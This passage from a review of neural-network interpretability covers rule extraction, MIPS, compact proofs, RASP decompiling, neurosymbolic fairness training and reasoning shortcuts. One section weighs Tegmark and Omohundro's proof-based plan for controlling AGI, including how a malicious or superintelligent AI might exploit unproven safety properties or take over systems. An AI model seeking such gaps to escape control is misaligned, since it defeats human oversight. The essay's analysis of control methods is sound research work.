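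Potts's criticism was stronger in October than it is now, because the November studies provided the measurements that the essay lacked. But Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent.

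| Model family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models in each of these families needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose steeply, and a person has more to read in a larger model.

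The 320-of-4,096 figure also leaves out an expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. Keeping 12 percent would have been enough if all the active neurons had been ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. It is unknown whether this is also true of the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

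The choice of text could matter as well. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the labels tested on gibberish, new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and attempts to bypass its safeguards. This is reasonable because people most need explanations when a model behaves unexpectedly. A label that works on ordinary text may fail on these inputs, just as the rule for copying numbers failed outside the training range.

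### From a label to a rule

Even an accurate English description of a neuron is not yet a logical predicate. A predicate such as "x is an even number" is either true or false for each value of x. The description "responds to the Titanic" leaves open whether a passage about another shipwreck counts. The neuron's output is also a number, which later neurons take as input, so someone has to choose a threshold to turn it into a true-or-false condition.

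The finding that strong activations have most of the influence helps the case for rule extraction, because a high threshold might preserve much of what matters, though it will still lose some information. Odense and d'Avila Garcez used one threshold per neuron and found no short, accurate rules for most inner layers of their digit networks.

A predicate also needs to support further conclusions. Arora and colleagues came closest to this with questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found small sets of neurons that represent the intermediate step, the state, and changing those neurons' activity changed the answer. The corresponding rule is:

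if city x is in state y, and z is the capital of y, then answer z

The neurons for Texas supply one value of y. To establish that the model follows the general rule, researchers would have to show that the same mechanism works for other cities and states. Otherwise, the model might have a separate route for each familiar example.

Naming neurons could make some extracted rules much shorter, as in the XOR example, because the rules could refer to intermediate results by names a reader understands. The 2026 studies are beginning to provide such names.

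Naming the neurons does not shorten a long description, however. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token. Listing their labels for a single token would take more than 5,700 pages, at one line per neuron and 50 lines per page, not counting rules for how the neurons interact. For a narrow question, such as the choice between "has" and "have", 200 labelled neurons may be manageable. A short rule for the whole model would require a simpler pattern in how the neurons interact, so some researchers try to recover entire algorithms instead of labelling parts.

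## Turning a trained network into a program that can be checked

Someone who recovers an algorithm from a network and writes it as ordinary code can run the code in place of the network and prove things about it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases a plan for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI) on this idea. It sets the strictest requirement in the debate, a complete program with a proof attached, whereas d'Avila Garcez and Lamb would accept explanations of single decisions as a fallback.

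### Learning with a network, running a program

The plan has four steps:

1. A neural network learns the task.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification, which is a formal statement of what the finished program must and must not do.
3. AI turns what the network has learned into ordinary code.
4. AI finds a proof that the code meets the specification, and a simple checking program confirms the proof.

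For the loan network, the specification might be that paying off a debt never turns an approval into a refusal. The one-line program approves a loan if the applicant has a steady job and does not have both high debt and a missed payment. The proof is also short. Debt appears in the code only as part of a reason to refuse, so removing it cannot cause a refusal.

In the full plan, powerful computer chips would run only code that came with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write the code and the proof but not the checker. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because the checker would reject a false proof. Checkers can be very small; the one for the proof language MetaMath has 300 lines of Python.

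Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify easily. They argue that networks are good at learning because the error varies gradually as the weights change, so training can follow the direction that reduces it. A search through Python programs has no such direction to follow. This advantage no longer matters once training is over, so they expect conventional code to run just as efficiently.

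A trained network is itself a program, so a program as efficient as the network certainly exists. But the plan requires a program that is also easier to prove things about, and the argument about learning does not show that such a program exists.

Because the code replaces the network, its fidelity to the network no longer matters. If an extraction mistake makes the code violate the specification, no valid proof will exist, but a mistake that the specification doesn't cover will go unnoticed.

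Tegmark and Omohundro call this plan "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle. Their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the assumptions. They conclude that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a malicious AGI may find it. They are right that a proof exists if the property can't be violated, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to find or store. Failing to find one is therefore weak evidence of a flaw. The plan needs programs with short proofs, which is a much stronger requirement than that a proof exists.

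### From hidden states to Python

Tegmark's group tested the extraction step on small networks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, which automatically converts a recurrent neural network into Python. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a memory, called the hidden state, which it updates after each item:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

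yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current item, hᵢ is the hidden state and yᵢ is the output. The functions f and g are small neural networks, and MIPS tries to replace both with formulas. It works as follows:

1. Train networks of different sizes and look for the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify the weights. Many sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS converts them to a standard form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
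3. Find the discrete states. MIPS records the hidden states and checks whether they form clusters that could represent bits or whole numbers. If a hidden value is only ever 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, for example, every gap is a multiple of 1.5. The values are then 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5, and k is the whole number that the network is storing.
4. Fit formulas. With discrete states, f and g become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces each table.

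In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, enough to represent two bits. One was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry. MIPS found a formula for each:

- The answer digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the old carry are 1.
- The new carry is 1 if at least two of those three are 1.

The formulas are an XOR and a 2-of-3 rule. Two ten-digit binary numbers have more than a million possible combinations, but the program stays short because it has a variable for the carry and repeats the same formulas for every digit. Plain if-then rules about the inputs can't include a carry variable or repeat formulas across digits.

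Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks, and it produced a correct program for 32. The table gives examples.

| Type of task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | base 2 | bases 3 to 7 |
| Running total, keeping only the remainder after division | by 3 | by 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 |
| Remembering recent numbers | sum of the last 2 to 7 numbers | none |
| Comparing numbers | absolute difference between the last two | smallest, largest or most frequent so far |
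| Simulating motion | free motion, gravity, a spring | a magnetic field |

Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. Sometimes the hidden states were nearly discrete but noisy, so the lookup table had a few wrong entries and MIPS could not find the formula, though a person could still work it out from the same table. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, so there were no separate states to find.

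The success rate would probably be lower on ordinary networks. Michaud and colleagues dropped every task that their networks had not learned perfectly, so they never tried MIPS on a network that made mistakes on the tests. They also compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that had to write a program from examples. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks but missed 13 that MIPS solved. That model is long out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether MIPS would add anything to current ones.

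Some of the extracted programs are correct but odd. The program for a running total starts a counter at 884, subtracts each new number from it, and outputs 884 minus the counter. A reader can see that this works, but 884 comes from the network's encoding and has nothing to do with addition.

Michaud and colleagues carried out the proof step for the binary adder by translating it by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proving that it adds correctly. They say the proof covers any binary numbers, but the theorem covers only ten-digit ones. A computer could have tested all of the roughly one million pairs instead. The proof shows that the chain from network to verified code can work, and in the talk *Provably Safe AI* Tegmark calls it a toy example.

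### Shorter proofs through understanding

Another option is to keep the network and use an understanding of its algorithm to prove something about it directly. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 small transformers. Each reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. The theorems have the form

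average accuracy over all possible inputs ≥ b

and the aim is to prove a high value of b with little computation.

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent. But each number added to the list multiplies the work by more than 64.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the transformers solve the task. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 in value multiplies the weight by about 3.4. For the list 3, 9, 10, 5, the number 10 gets about 77 percent of the attention and 9 gets about 22 percent. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention, so the model's answer is 10.

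Because the head computes a weighted average, a proof can skip most lists. In the list 3, 8, 10, 5, for example, the largest number is 10 and the last is 5. Suppose the network is right on every list with the same largest and last numbers whose other numbers are all 3s or all 8s. Then it must also be right on such lists when 3s and 8s both appear. A proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them, relying on the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

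| Proof method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace parts of the network with simpler approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |

Using just the structure of the network cut the work by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Later savings were much smaller and lowered the guarantee far more. The networks were equally accurate throughout. The guarantees fell because the researchers' explanation left out some of what the network does, and a proof must use the worst case for anything unexplained.

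This makes the guarantee a useful test of an explanation. Among proofs of the same kind, Gross and colleagues got better guarantees for networks that matched their explanation more closely. The guarantee covers every possible input, while a fidelity score from a test set covers only the inputs in that set. Both are averages, so a good result can still hide rare failures.

The main obstacle was the part of the network left unexplained. Several matrices, or tables of weights, determine where the network attends. A simple pattern approximates each one well, leaving small errors with no visible structure. The combined error in the real network is small, but proving this requires multiplying the full matrices, which the method was meant to avoid. When Gross and colleagues instead assumed the worst combination, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed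 practically nothing.

For example, a hundred errors of +1 or −1 with random signs usually add up to about 10 in either direction, but a proof that must hold for any combination of signs has to allow for 100.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, some true statements about networks have no short proof for better tools to find. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. This might work for larger networks, but it would give up the certainty that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

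### Decompiling transformers

A newer method, described in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026), recovers whole programs from transformers. The programs are written in a version of RASP, a programming language whose commands correspond to a transformer's operations. One command selects positions in the text, another combines the information at those positions, and a third applies a function at each position.

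They prove that they can translate a transformer built like GPT-2 into this language exactly, as long as a simpler, linear calculation can replace one rescaling step in its layers. But the program needs a variable for each path that information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer transformer became 56 lines of code and a four-layer one became 16,201,616.

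The method then simplifies the program. It removes parts that have little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces learned tables of numbers with standard operations such as "find the same character". Both programs for the most frequent character shrank to three lines, which count the characters and pick the most common one. At least in this case, the faithful translation's 16 million lines greatly exaggerated the complexity of what the network had learned.

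Huang and colleagues trained transformers on algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. They used inputs of up to about 50 characters or numbers for training and inputs up to three times as long for testing.

| Type of task | Decompiled, if the transformer handled longer inputs | Decompiled, if it did not |
|---|---|---|
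| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

One success was a language of brackets nested at most four deep. The extracted program compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. It allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are open.

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures on transformers that could not handle longer inputs to the networks themselves, which probably rely on rules of thumb that no short program captures. This is plausible and fits the earlier evidence that a neat rule describes a network well only if the network has learned it. But it makes decompiling less useful for finding faults, because the method works less well on networks that generalise poorly, which are the ones people most need to inspect.

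The extracted programs also come without proof that they match the transformers. Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if it makes the same predictions as the transformer on at least 90 percent of randomly chosen inputs, which could leave a tenth of the inputs unexplained. Anyone using the program as a replacement would still have to prove that it meets a specification.

The transformers had up to four layers, and each learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple program could express a whole language model, because its training data are so varied, but they are more hopeful about parts of one. Language models contain "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The program extracted for copying text works the same way. It is an open question whether their method can recover such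 programs from a real language model.

### AI-written proofs for ordinary software

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct. They correctly predicted that AI would soon make proofs much easier. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The company's model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, mostly on its own, in 13 million lines of the proof language Lean.

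Software proofs followed in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such work used to take experts years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). That month the security company Zellic also published what it believes is the first machine-checked proof covering a complete run of a Linux program on standard PC processors. The project combines leading AI models with expert guidance (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

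Nobody has to read 180 million lines to trust them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

These advances do not carry over directly to neural networks. The code that runs a network is short and mostly multiplies and adds. An AI could probably prove that the loan network's code never crashes, but the proof would not show whom the bank refuses, because that depends on the weights. Human programmers also divide their code into parts with separate purposes, and they usually have an argument for why each part works. Tegmark and Omohundro expect proofs to follow such arguments. A trained network does not come with one, so extraction would have to supply it.

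AI could help with extraction too. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and their colleagues designed 102 proof strategies for one tiny task. Gross and Agrawal are also among the researchers behind Anthropic's software proofs. AI agents could try many more strategies, but more work won't help if a network's errors have no structure that a short proof could use.

Better AI also makes extraction less necessary. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that a language model could write the code directly, without anyone examining a network's weights. For tasks like binary addition or sorting, this is now the easier way to get a verified program. Extraction is worth the effort only if a network can do something that neither people nor language models can program. Recognising pedestrians is an example, but nobody can write an exact specification for that either.

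The most promising problems may be those whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a network learned to produce unusually efficient railway timetables. The specification could require that no two trains occupy the same stretch of track at once, and the extracted code could be valuable even if nobody knew why its timetables were so good. Michaud and colleagues hope that MIPS could discover new algorithms in this way, but so far it has succeeded only on simple tasks that people already know how to program.

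### What a specification can cover

As proofs become easier to produce, the specification matters more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had an AI model formalise one of the company's software kits, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They welcome the result but say it does not establish whether the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model and specification it uses. They are right, though they have an interest in the point because their employer sells verification services. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about the technology and notes that verified systems can still have bugs.

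The proofs about the 123 libraries have such limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they establish that the libraries won't crash when run in any of 239 specific ways, on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a processor and operating system. A library that returned a wrong answer without crashing could still pass.

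Requirements about the physical world are much harder to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that synthesise DNA to refuse any job without a proof of safety. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require exact rules for how it could affect a human body. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of such rules. A prover would also need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very difficult to get. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as saying that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics changes.

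Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that requirements such as not driving humanity extinct are hard to formalise. They propose starting with requirements about computers, for example that nobody can get into a system without valid credentials. Such proofs involve no biology and would make it harder for criminals or a hostile AI to take over important systems. For physical devices, they want researchers to develop approximate models with known limits on the error, and to prove that the probability of harm is below a stated level.

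This answer works well for many engineering problems, but less well for the threat that concerns Tegmark and Omohundro. The error limits would have to come from measurements, which cannot cover every situation, and a superintelligent opponent would look for the situations that were not measured. A DNA machine could instead accept only sequences on an approved list. That rule is easy to verify, but safety would depend on the experts who wrote the list, and the machine could not make anything new without their approval.

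Dickson's objection is much weaker against proofs about a program's own inputs and outputs. A bank could prove, without any model of the outside world, that its lending program never uses an applicant's postcode. A carmaker could prove that its software brakes whenever the camera system reports a pedestrian, but not that the system reports every pedestrian, since no formula defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

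*Formal Verification is Overrated* also objects that verified software could not compete with generally capable AI, so it is no substitute for making such AI safe. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer depends on moving a network's abilities into code without losing performance. Researchers have done this for adding binary numbers and matching brackets, but not for translation or conversation, which Tegmark and Omohundro list among the tasks that networks do better than any program people know how to write.

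## Correcting a network through extracted logic

People can also use extracted knowledge to correct a network instead of replacing it. In the neurosymbolic cycle, they use logic to find the network's faults and then train it to remove them. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2024) proposes this as a way to make AI systems follow human values. A person queries a trained network with a logical formula, such as "every striped, horse-like animal is a zebra", and gets a number for how true the formula is of the network. If the person disagrees with what the network has learned, they write a formula it should satisfy instead, and training continues from the existing weights with that formula as an extra goal.

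Querying is a limited form of extraction because it tests only rules that someone has already thought of, whereas TREPAN can produce rules that nobody expected.

### How a formula becomes a training goal

The method uses Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016. In ordinary logic, a statement is either true or false, so a small change to a network's weights usually makes no difference to its truth, and training has nothing to follow. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which truth can be any number from 0 to 1. The network's output for "this applicant will default" serves as the truth value of that statement. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, combine such values as follows:

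not a = 1 − a

a and b = a × b

a or b = a + b − a × b

if a then b = 1 − a + a × b

Under one fairness rule, the network should predict default for a woman if and only if it predicts default for a man in the same risk group. Its output might be 0.8 for one woman and 0.3 for one man.

- "If she defaults, he defaults" has a truth value of 1 − 0.8 + 0.24 = 0.44.
- "If he defaults, she defaults" has a truth value of 1 − 0.3 + 0.24 = 0.94.
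- The rule requires both, so its truth value for this pair is 0.44 × 0.94 = 0.41.

The simplest way to score the rule for everyone is to average over all pairs. If the only other pair scores 0.75, the average is 0.58. The training loss is 1 minus this, or 0.42, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The training examples enter as rules too, such as "everyone in the data who defaulted is a defaulter", so the network has to balance fairness against accuracy. (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez replace the plain average with a generalised mean, which they describe as a way to make rules stricter. The formula they print would make this rule more lenient, at 0.66, so it may be a misprint.)

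The fairness rule does not specify whose prediction should change. Lowering the woman's output to 0.3 increases the pair's truth value to 0.62, but raising the man's to 0.8 increases it to 0.71. The rule alone therefore favours treating both as likely defaulters, and only the training examples can counteract this.

Fuzzy logic also distorts the rule, because unequal outputs can score higher than equal ones. Two outputs of 0.5 score 0.56, while outputs of 0.1 and 0.3 score 0.68. The score also depends on how the rule is worded. Rewriting it as "both default or neither does" keeps its meaning in ordinary logic but lowers the original pair's score from 0.41 to 0.35. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a review of systems that combine networks with logic, lists this dependence on wording as a known weakness of fuzzy methods.

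### The fairness experiments

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez first tried the method on simulated loan applicants. *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned* (Wagner, 2022) gives the sample size as 5,000 of each gender. Men and women were equally creditworthy, but reporting errors distorted the women's records. A network trained on these records treated the genders differently, and SHAP showed how much each feature contributed to the disparity. The researchers divided each gender into five groups by true creditworthiness, added one fairness rule per group and continued training. The disparity fell from 0.64 to less than 0.001.

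A real bank doesn't know its applicants' true creditworthiness, so for real data the researchers used the network's own predictions to divide people into groups. They tested the method on three standard datasets.

| Dataset | People | Prediction | Protected characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | income | gender |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | reoffending | race |
| German | 1,000 | credit risk | gender |

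One measure of fairness was the rate of positive predictions in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the other group. A common rule of thumb requires this ratio to be at least 0.8. Without the fairness rules, it was at most 0.4 on every dataset. With them, the networks met the thresholds for both the ratio and a second measure, the difference in prediction rates. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also report that accuracy was 7.1 percent higher on average than with a rival method for training fair networks.

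These are good results for training with logical rules, but the fairness measures were close to what the rules required. The method matches the fifth of women with the highest predictions to the fifth of men with the highest predictions, and so on down. Making the matched groups equal pushes the overall rates for women and men together, whether or not women and men really differ. Someone who defines fairness as equal error rates might object to the result. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that definitions of fairness can be incompatible, and argue that logic makes it easy to swap one for another. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness* (Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues, 2025) has since used Logic Tensor Networks for a different definition.

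The real-data experiments are weaker evidence for the full cycle. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez already knew that these datasets led to unfair predictions, so they didn't need an explanation method to discover the problem.

### From pictures to predicates

Rules about loans can use the columns of a table, but a rule about zebras needs a predicate for stripes. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez adapt concept activation vectors, a technique that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. A user collects pictures that show stripes and others that do not, runs them all through the network, and records the activity of one layer. A simple classifier, called a linear probe, then learns to tell the two sets of activity apart. In its usual form it computes

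stripes(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

where h(x) is the layer's activity for picture x, w and b are learned, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, as in Frosst and Hinton's tree. The weights w are the concept activation vector, the direction in which the layer's activity changes as a picture becomes more "striped". Kim and colleagues used it to measure how sensitive a network's answer is to a concept. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez use the probe's output as a truth value, so that stripes can appear in formulas.

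*Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) first reported an experiment on GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Each probe was trained on 150 pictures of a concept and 150 without it. The formula "every striped member of the horse family is a zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 pictures. The network also classified a quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat, as a zebra.

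To change this, they added the rule that a striped member of the horse family is not a zebra unless it is black and white. After five rounds of training, the rule's truth value had risen from 0.09 to 0.94. The network's zebra score for the quagga was now 0.08, while the score for "striped member of the horse family" was 0.97. The network had stopped calling the quagga a zebra without losing the concepts it shares with zebras. (Biologists do class the quagga as a zebra, so this shows control over the network rather than a correction.)

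The truth values are hard to interpret. In this logic, an if-then rule is almost true whenever its "if" part is false, so a picture of a bus supports both rules, and a score of 0.98 could partly reflect pictures without any striped horses. A plain average of 0.09 for the second rule is possible only if, according to the probes, at least nine in ten pictures showed striped horses that were not black and white. Neither paper specifies which pictures were used, or whether the retrained network still recognised ordinary zebras and other objects. A probe also shows only that a layer contains information about stripes, not that the network uses it to recognise zebras.

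### Logic, English and human feedback

Kambhampati and colleagues wanted symbols as a common language but did not insist on logic. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez do insist on it, and they argue that exchanging text with a language model is not enough because natural language is "informal and ambiguous".

Logic is useful for correcting a network because a formula gives a number that people can compare before and after training, and that training can directly improve. But the formula's predicates can be vague, like "high debt" in the loan rules, and "black and white" means whatever a probe learned from a few hundred pictures. In fuzzy logic, two formulas that are equivalent in classical logic can also have different truth values. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez suggest software that translates English questions into logic. This would make the method easier to use, but the translation could introduce the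 same ambiguity unless the user can check the resulting formula.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also call the standard way of aligning language models "unethical and ineffective". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds of answer they prefer. The two researchers object that companies exploit workers in poor countries and expose them to hate speech and images of child abuse for hours a day. They also object to aligning a model after training it on huge amounts of unfiltered data.

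The concern for workers is serious, but it does not show that the training is ineffective, and the paper does not compare the two methods. Logical rules would not remove the need for such work, because a probe for hate speech needs examples of hate speech, though it might need far fewer. Human feedback can also cover qualities that are hard to write as a formula, such as whether an answer is helpful. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez leave adapting their cycle to large language models for future research.

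### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A network can satisfy every rule even though its concepts mean the wrong things, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and Teso (2023) analyse this problem in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* and conclude that it casts doubt on how trustworthy and interpretable existing systems are.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate it with a system that adds handwritten digits. A network identifies the digit in each picture, and a fixed rule adds the two digits. The training data label each pair of pictures only with its sum. Suppose there are just two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5.

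| Digit in the picture | Intended value | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The shortcut gives 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so both answers are right and the addition rule holds. But the explanation "9, because 3 + 6" is false, and the system answers 10 instead of 7 for a new pair, a 2 and a 5.

There are many such shortcuts. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 assignments fit the data, and only one of them is intended. Extra requirements reduce the number of assignments that fit.

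| What the system must get right | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sums and the products | 4 |
| The sums, the products, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| The two sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Swapping the values of 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, so Marconato and colleagues are mistaken when they write that sums and products together leave only the intended assignment.

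More data won't always correct a network that has confused two concepts. If the task is to decide whether two binary digits differ, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every answer right. Similarly, a driving system with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" still stops whenever it should if its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians. If engineers reuse that network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, it could drive at pedestrians. A formal proof that the original car stops for pedestrians would not reveal the confusion.

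Wagner and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge the problem and expect their cycle to reduce it, because people can compare truth values with their own understanding. Truth values alone cannot reveal a shortcut, which satisfies the rules by definition. Someone has to add a rule or examples that separate the confused concepts.

Their own experiments are less exposed to shifts in a concept's meaning than the digit adder, because the data directly supply gender, race and the outcome to predict, and the image probes learn from labelled pictures. Retraining could still cause such a shift. For instance, the network could satisfy the new zebra rule by representing the quagga as black and white. The quagga's low zebra score suggests that this did not happen, but the evidence comes from only one animal.

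### How well the remedies work

Marconato and colleagues compare ten remedies in their review, updated in August 2026. Researchers have tested seven of them, and the table shows whether each one prevented all shortcuts.

| Remedy | Digit arithmetic | Simple shapes | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts in the training data | yes | yes | no |
| Label a few typical examples of each concept | yes | yes | no |
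| Train on several tasks at once | yes | untested | untested |
| Work backwards from the right answer to likely concepts | yes | untested | no |
| Require concepts from which the input can be rebuilt | yes | untested | untested |
| Encourage the network to use all its concepts | untested | untested | no |
| Process each object separately | untested | no (one of two datasets) | untested |

None of the four remedies tested on driving scenes removed every shortcut. Some remedies worked on digits, but their success depends on the task. Rebuilding the input would not prevent the shortcut in the addition example, because the four digits still have four different values.

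Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy, but it can take a lot of work. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, and twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. Large pretrained models could supply the labels with less human work, but they sometimes misidentify basic visual concepts.

The problem gets worse when a system learns its rules as well as its concepts, because it can then combine wrong concepts with wrong rules and still give the right answers. Marconato and colleagues report that learning both can create vastly more shortcuts, and that the system may still learn the wrong rules even when the concepts are labelled. This matters for rule extraction because an ordinary network starts with neither concepts nor rules.

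Some newer methods try to reveal shortcuts instead of removing them. One method, BEARS, trains five to ten networks and encourages them to learn different concepts that all give the right answers. If the networks disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights, their averaged prediction is uncertain only about the first two. NeSyDM, a 2026 method, matches or improves on these results with a single model. People can label the uncertain concepts first, which takes fewer labels than choosing examples by an ordinary network's confidence. This would help the neurosymbolic cycle, because a person would know which concepts to check before writing a rule that relies on them.

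## Whether people need symbolic explanations

People can correct a network by reading its extracted rules only if they understand those rules, and advocates mostly assume that they can. Stan and colleagues write that symbolic explanations fit human reasoning better than highlighted pixels or feature scores do, but their review found few studies that tested explanations on people.

The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning in 1988. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also writes out what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner teaches the result to people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data alone. Readable rules therefore meet the ultra-strong standard only if people learn from them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) favours this standard because it allows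 explanations to be tested empirically.

### Learning from rules

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) ran the first experiment to meet Michie's highest standard, reported in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They used Metagol, a program that finds logical rules to fit a set of examples. Their 43 participants, all cognitive science students, studied a made-up chemistry in which some pairs of substances released heat. The hidden rule had the same structure as "X is a grandparent of Y".

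In one group of 22 students, only one could work out the rule from a few examples. The other 21 averaged 1.8 out of 7 on a test, then 5.2 on a similar test after reading Metagol's rules. A second group of 21, who read the rules without first trying to work out the rule themselves, averaged 4.3, so practice does not explain the improvement.

The gain may look larger than it was, because five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers. Guessing on those would have earned about 2.5 points, so the students who scored 1.8 had probably left questions unanswered. All the participants also knew logic and Prolog, the programming language of the rules. Nobody received the rule as an English sentence, so the experiment shows that stating a rule helps, but not that logical notation does. Metagol had learned the rules directly from data, so the experiment did not test rules that might describe a network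 inaccurately.

In another experiment, 78 students read short programs defining four family relations and tried to name each relation. Only 32 correctly named the hardest one, "ancestor", which is the usual example of a rule that generalizes beyond its training data. Those 32 averaged 5.8 out of 7 on questions about it, while students who gave a wrong name averaged 3.1. Programs with familiar terms such as "mother" were easier to understand than programs with arbitrary labels, which suggests that people may struggle with extracted rules that use labels such as "neuron 17".

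### Length, layout and new terms

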